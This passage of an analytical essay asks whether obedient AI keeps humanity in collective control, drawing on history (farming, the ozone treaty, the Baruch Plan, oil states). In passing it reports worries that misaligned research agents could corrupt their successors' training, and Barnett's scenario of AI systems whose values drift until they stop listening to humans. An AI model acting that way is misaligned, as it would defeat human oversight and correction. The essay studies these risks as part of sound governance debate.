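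Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about handing research to *misaligned* agents, which could corrupt the training of their successors. That danger doesn't arise in the composition argument, which starts from the assumption that the agents are aligned. If every agent were obedient, Anthropic could safely let AI review more of the work, but humans could still stop directing the research. For example, a manager who told an obedient agent to "find something worth researching" would get a project that suited her but that she hadn't chosen.

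Even if people keep directing every consequential decision, fewer of them may do so. The Decoder reports that in one future Anthropic has described, humans stay in control of the direction while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. A human would still direct each important decision, but 9,900 people who would once have had some part in the work would have none.

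## Whether humanity ever controlled outcomes

Obedient AI would give humanity collective control only under conditions that are hard to meet, and some people reply that humanity has never met them. They argue that wars, markets, technologies and customs have always changed without anybody steering them, so people would lose no control they ever had if nobody steered a world of aligned AI.

### The objection

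Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks there is a fairly strong sense in which humanity has never controlled its own future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex or that slavery would become common. Nobody really chose the modern world either, or understood it while it was forming. As long as competition is strong or societies drift at random, he writes, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future".

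Guive Assadi's main historical example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is the spread of farming. According to Assadi, farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers did. If a valley could feed 50 foragers or 500 farmers, the farmers would usually win a fight over it. Foragers had to leave, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years almost everyone farmed. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, so most people would probably have refused the change if asked. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision.

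Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the boldest version of the claim that humanity never controlled outcomes. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They reject the comparison of humanity to a ship's captain and instead compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in the water.

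Their evidence is that different people keep arriving at the same inventions. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a society that had developed apart from his own for over 10,000 years but also had irrigation, money, tax officials and a standing army.

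According to this argument, attempts to hold technologies back have mostly failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing presses but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

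The economist Robin Hanson extends the point to culture. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reconstructs a talk he gave in 2024. Hanson thinks that competition between cultures does more to keep them well adapted than change within any single culture does. The world once had many separate cultures, and war and famine removed the ones with ruinous customs. Over the last couple of centuries most of them have merged, and war and famine have become rarer, so customs now change with little to correct them. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution*, he blames this for falling birth rates.

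Hanson finds this alarming. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying "I do in fact see my culture as broken". But he sees no reason to single out AI. Human culture is already flexible enough to produce a very wide range of values, he wrote in a passage that Garfinkel quotes. Garfinkel answered that biology at least biases people strongly towards certain values, and AI systems may not share those biases.

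Two older essays give a general reason why nobody controls outcomes. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander describes competitions in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest have to copy them or drop out. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines beings who spend some time on things they enjoy, such as hobbies and conversation, competing with others who only work. The workers gain resources faster, and eventually nobody who enjoys anything may be left.

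Neither Alexander nor Bostrom finds this reassuring. Alexander lists four things that have limited the harm from competition: spare resources, physical limits such as workers' need for sleep, rivals' need to please customers and voters, and agreements between people. He expects technology to weaken all four, and hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and can end the competition. Bostrom also thinks only a single authority at the top could reliably stop it.

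A milder version of the objection grants that ordinary people once had more control but claims that they lost it before AI arrived. Its defenders often cite Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. After controlling for the preferences of the rich and of organised interest groups, the study found that the average American's preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics who reanalysed the data found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that the rich got their way on only slightly more than half of the rest. The study is therefore better evidence that influence is unequal than that the public has none.

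### What the objection gives up

One argument is that aligned AI cannot cause humanity to lose collective control, because humanity never had it.

Anyone who argues that humanity never controlled outcomes has accepted that the composition inference fails. Early farmers each controlled their own plots and tools, and farming still spread across the world without anybody choosing it. Someone who holds this view cannot also say that obedient AI will keep humanity in collective control, because on their view humanity has no such control to keep. Garfinkel himself concludes that people who had assumed solving alignment was almost enough to give humanity control of its future should lower their estimate of what alignment research achieves, and may want to raise their estimate of coordination research.

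The objection also applies to only one of the four readings of "humanity stays in control". Foragers had a say in where their band camped, and kings could decline to start a particular war, even though foragers could not choose the future of the species and kings could not choose the course of European history. Garfinkel uses the example of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Its inhabitants may have almost as much control over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less over their own lives.

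He suggests replacing "losing control of our future" with three clearer worries. Even the most powerful people might come to have unusually little influence over the world around them. People might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future for the first time. He thinks all three could happen even if AI systems behave roughly as their users intend.

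The last worry shows what is wrong with the second step of the objection. A ten-year-old heir has never controlled the estate that will be hers at eighteen, but a trustee who gambles it away still takes something from her. One of Garfinkel's commenters similarly argued that humanity could lose the potential to control its future without ever having used it.

The objection is reassuring only if the unsteered outcome will be good. Barnett and his co-founders argue that it will be, and expect full automation to bring medical cures and vast wealth. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts much of their view that technology shapes society, but criticizes them for spending only a paragraph and a half on this claim and offering no evidence. Even if the outcome is inevitable, it could still be terrible.

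In the discussion collected in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Barnett adds that he objects to AI systems taking power by force, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, if humans willingly handed power over through law and trade. This is a moral judgement about humans losing control, and it doesn't depend on whether they ever had it.

### Control by degrees

People can control part of an outcome or have control for a limited time. Saying that humanity "never controlled" outcomes overlooks this by treating control as something people either have or lack.

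In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing. According to Assadi, they solved this without any outside authority by limiting the number of licences, dividing the water into numbered spots, and drawing lots for where each boat would start. Every day each boat moved one spot along. A fisher who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user that morning, so the fishers could enforce the system themselves. They controlled their own fishery but had no influence over the price of fish.

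Barnett and colleagues' history also includes some cases of human control. They concede that the United States nearly ended its nuclear power industry and that countries everywhere have refrained from cloning people. They attribute the first to the availability of substitutes, such as gas for heating homes, and the second to the decades cloning would take to give any country an advantage. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, though delaying or regulating it may still be possible.

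Delay can be very valuable. The American restrictions on encryption lasted about five years before they collapsed, and Barnett and colleagues count this as a failure. But five more years to prepare for the automation of most jobs would let a country rewrite its tax system and retrain a large part of its workforce. One participant in the discussion of their essay illustrated why the pace of change matters, even when the end result is the same, by comparing stopping a car from 60 miles an hour with the brakes to stopping it with a wall.

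Another participant offered China's monopoly on silk as an example of successful control. Foreigners had strong reasons to learn how to make silk, but the secret did not spread west for centuries, from around 100 BCE until some time between 200 and 600 CE. The case is weak evidence about AI, because a technique that depends on silkworms and skilled workers is easier to keep secret than software. It does count against the claim that valuable technologies always spread quickly.

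Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence against human control than it seems. If Bell had never lived, Gray would have introduced the telephone, but nobody could have predicted from the device who would run the network. In the United States a private company built a near-monopoly, while in Britain the Post Office took over almost the whole network in 1912. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago makes a related argument against Mechanize, that people can speed up some technologies relative to others and so influence the kind of world in which each arrives. For human control, who owns an AI system and who can change its instructions matter at least as much as when it was invented.

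### The ozone treaty and the atomic bomb

The ozone layer provides the best evidence that people can control something on a planetary scale. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light, which nobody had intended. In 1985 British scientists reported that a deep hole in the layer was opening over Antarctica every spring.

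Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half its 1986 level by the end of the century, and gave poorer countries ten more years. It also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in CFCs with them.

The Montreal Protocol's original target for cutting CFCs was too weak, because the gases stay in the air for decades. Suppose the air holds 2,000 units of a gas and loses a fiftieth of it, or 40 units, a year. If factories release 100 units a year, the stock grows by 60, and if they halve their releases, it still grows by 10. Governments understood this and tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end rich countries' use of CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. By 2009 every member of the United Nations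 had ratified the treaty. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists reported in 2022 that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world, and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

This fits the definition of collective control quite well. Governments even corrected their first answer when they found it inadequate. The objection that humanity never controlled outcomes is therefore too strong.

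Barnett and colleagues could answer that CFCs, like nuclear power, had substitutes. This is partly right, although companies developed many of the substitutes only once they expected a ban. A stronger answer is that the ozone problem was barely a trap, at least for the country that mattered most. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the long-run benefits to Americans would be around $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and about $3.6 trillion if all the parties joined in. The United States therefore didn't need its rivals' promises before it acted. The ten insurers that ended human review were in a different position, because acting alone made each firm worse off.

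An earlier attempt at control had the opposite incentives. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority should own or manage every dangerous part of atomic energy, from uranium mines to processing plants. It would inspect all countries and punish violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

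Garfinkel uses this case to show that losing a chance of control may have little to do with engineering. The bombs did what their owners wanted, and the failure was political. Some control remained afterwards, though. One of Mechanize's critics noted that countries have cut their stockpiles far below their peak and that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

AI looks more like nuclear weapons than CFCs, because whoever holds back alone may quickly fall behind. The heads of AI companies who called for a slower pace in 2026 faced this problem. AI would look more like CFCs if some country came to think that the danger to its own citizens outweighed any lead it could gain.

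### Institutions that nobody steered

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well, partly because these systems needed people. If AI removes that need, people can lose the benefit, so the argument doesn't depend on humanity ever having controlled these systems.

The historian Charles Tilly gave an influential account of how this worked in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which Kulveit cites. European rulers needed money and soldiers to win wars, and their subjects demanded something in return for providing them.

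Suppose a king has an income of 100, of which 80 comes from taxes on merchants and 20 from his own mines. The merchants demand a parliament that must approve new taxes, and a third of them refuse to pay until they get it, which costs the king about 27. If the parliament would cost him 15, he agrees to it. Now suppose 90 comes from the mines and 10 from the merchants. The same revolt costs him about 3, and he ignores it. In the first kingdom, later generations inherit a parliament even though nobody planned a constitution. The merchants wanted lower taxes and the king wanted money.

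A commenter on Kulveit's posts objected that rulers needed people's labour through most of history and still treated them very badly. The commenter argued that things improved only when firearms made large armies of ordinary men worth having, and will get worse again once AI weapons make those armies useless, whatever happens to jobs. Kulveit replied that one kind of power can be converted into another, so a government that doesn't depend on taxes can hire mercenaries. He added that modern armies could already put down much larger revolts than they do, and that economic dependence and culture hold them back.

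Being needed protects people only if they can also withhold what others need from them. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, which made workers scarce. In England, landlords tried to hold wages down by law and failed, and serfdom faded away. In much of eastern Europe, landlords gradually tied peasants to the land more tightly. Peasants were just as necessary in both places, but English peasants could more easily leave for a better offer.

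This makes the argument about AI somewhat narrower and also stronger. People who can't withhold their work today may lose little influence if AI replaces it, but free workers and taxpayers in democracies could lose a lot, because a strike has no effect when nobody needs the strikers' work. Alexander's list of restraints supports this. The physical limits on his list protected workers because exhausted workers produce less, but machines that replace them don't need rest.

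### States that live on oil

Governments with large oil revenues are the closest thing to a test, since they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. If governments are accountable because they need their citizens, these governments should be less accountable.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries that exported more oil were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and region. He found support for three explanations: oil states taxed their people less and spent more on keeping them content, they spent more on security forces, and their people moved less often into the industrial and service jobs that tend to go with demands for democracy.

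Comparisons between countries can mislead, because something else may have made the oil states autocratic before they produced any oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using records that go back to the nineteenth century for some countries. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely on oil and minerals. If anything, they tended to become slightly more democratic.

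Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and its profit. In the same data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hold back democracy after that change. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism, which depends on who receives the money. But the researchers found the pattern by splitting the data after a first test had failed, which makes it less convincing than if they had predicted it.

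In an experiment in an Indonesian district, Laura Paler led some people to think of their local government's budget as their own taxes and others to think of it as a windfall (*Keeping the Public Purse*, 2013). The people who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the government and to act against the officials in charge. When Paler also told people how the government had spent the money, those who thought of it as a windfall cared about misuse too. So taxes may matter mostly because they prompt people to find out how the money is spent.

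Individual countries vary a good deal. Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil in 1969, became one of the richest oil states and remained a democracy. Kuwait's government gets most of its income from oil, but for decades the country had the liveliest elected parliament in the Gulf, which could question ministers and force them out. The emir suspended it in 2024.

The implications for AI are uncertain. Rich democracies would enter the transition with working courts and parliaments, as Norway entered its oil boom, which is reassuring. But Norway still taxes its citizens' wages, and its companies and ministries still need their labor. Even the most autocratic oil state has to keep its soldiers and police loyal. If AI did the work of soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, governments would no longer depend on them. On the other hand, governments might collect the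 income from AI through taxes on many companies, which could bargain with the state as the merchants did with the king. That would preserve some restraint on governments, but companies would exercise it rather than ordinary people.

### Whether people could go back

People have undone some developments that nobody chose. Garfinkel lists slavery as one that no one decided on, and governments abolished it across most of the world in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries after long campaigns. If AI made such arrangements permanent, people would lose the chance they had in the past to correct them.

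The reply doesn't always hold. Once farming had multiplied a valley's population by ten, the farmers could not return to foraging without nine in ten starving or moving away. Assadi thinks that the rapid technological change of recent centuries has kept competition from settling into its final form, because new technologies change which practices win. If technology stopped advancing, a bad arrangement could last indefinitely. Competition might also change what the people or machines in charge value, so that they would no longer want a different future by the time they could choose one.

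In a comment that Kulveit quotes, Barnett described how this could happen with AI systems that behave almost perfectly at the start. He imagined humans retiring, keeping their titles and leaving the real work of government to AI. The systems serve willingly at first, but over the years their values drift and they stop listening. He wrote then that this would be very bad, and that the best reason for hope was that people could ask AI to predict it and help prevent it. He still thinks things could go wrong this way, but says he should have made clear that he objects much less to a peaceful loss of power than to a violent one.

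The argument that aligned AI keeps humanity in control doesn't cover drift in the systems' values, since that would be a failure of alignment. But institutions could still drift while the systems stayed obedient. If a country's army, tax office and press all ran on AI that obeyed its officials, a later generation that disliked the arrangement would have to persuade those officials, because it would have no work, taxes or military service to withhold. Slaves and their allies could at least revolt, run away, boycott sugar and vote.

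### More control than people ever had

If humanity has had only weak control over its history, AI might also strengthen that control. *The Choice Transition* describes a world shaped so far by a succession of forces, without foresight about which would come next. It contrasts this with *deliberate steering*, in which somebody pursues large-scale aims with enough foresight to influence which forces come next. AI could bring this about by helping people predict and coordinate better. Kulveit makes a similar point against Mechanize. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent today, but says that it could become one, and that a civilisation able to act on purpose could choose among technologies.

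Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which might stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements among many states, or defences so good that a community can safely ignore its rivals. He argues that if all three fail, it is hard to see how people could choose their future. If each condition has a 40% chance of holding given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that none holds is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Lowering that to 5% would require a chance of about 63% for each.

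AI could help humanity control outcomes in three ways. Assadi suggests that it might keep leaders from misjudging a negotiation, as he thinks Germany, Austria and Russia did in 1914 when they expected a limited war. Cryptography might let a country prove that it has kept a promise, or that it could retaliate after an attack, without revealing anything else. AI systems could also carry out a society's decisions for centuries, because they need not die and people could reset them if their goals drifted.

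Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had a language model write joint statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. The participants criticised a draft and the model revised it. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. On Govier's account, a crowd lacks a way of reaching a decision together, and this method is a modest step towards one. But the groups had no power to carry out what they agreed, and their members had little to lose by agreeing.

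The harder problem is who would do the steering. A reader commenting on *The Choice Transition* pointed out that C. S. Lewis had raised it in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis expected that when humanity gained full control over human nature, a small group, whom he called the Conditioners, would hold that control and determine what everyone after them became. Assadi counts humanity as having chosen its future if *some* group of humans decided what goals to give the AI systems, so the thirty owners of obedient machines would qualify. Assadi also notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's output to about 15%, and that a similar jump could take a country with 15% today to 95%. A world government that began this way could stop destructive competition, but only its leaders would be sure of having a say.

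There is also a conflict between generations. If one generation used AI to lock in its values and reset the systems whenever those values began to shift, later generations would have no choice about the future. The governments that wrote the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, left their successors free to change it, and those successors needed to within three years.
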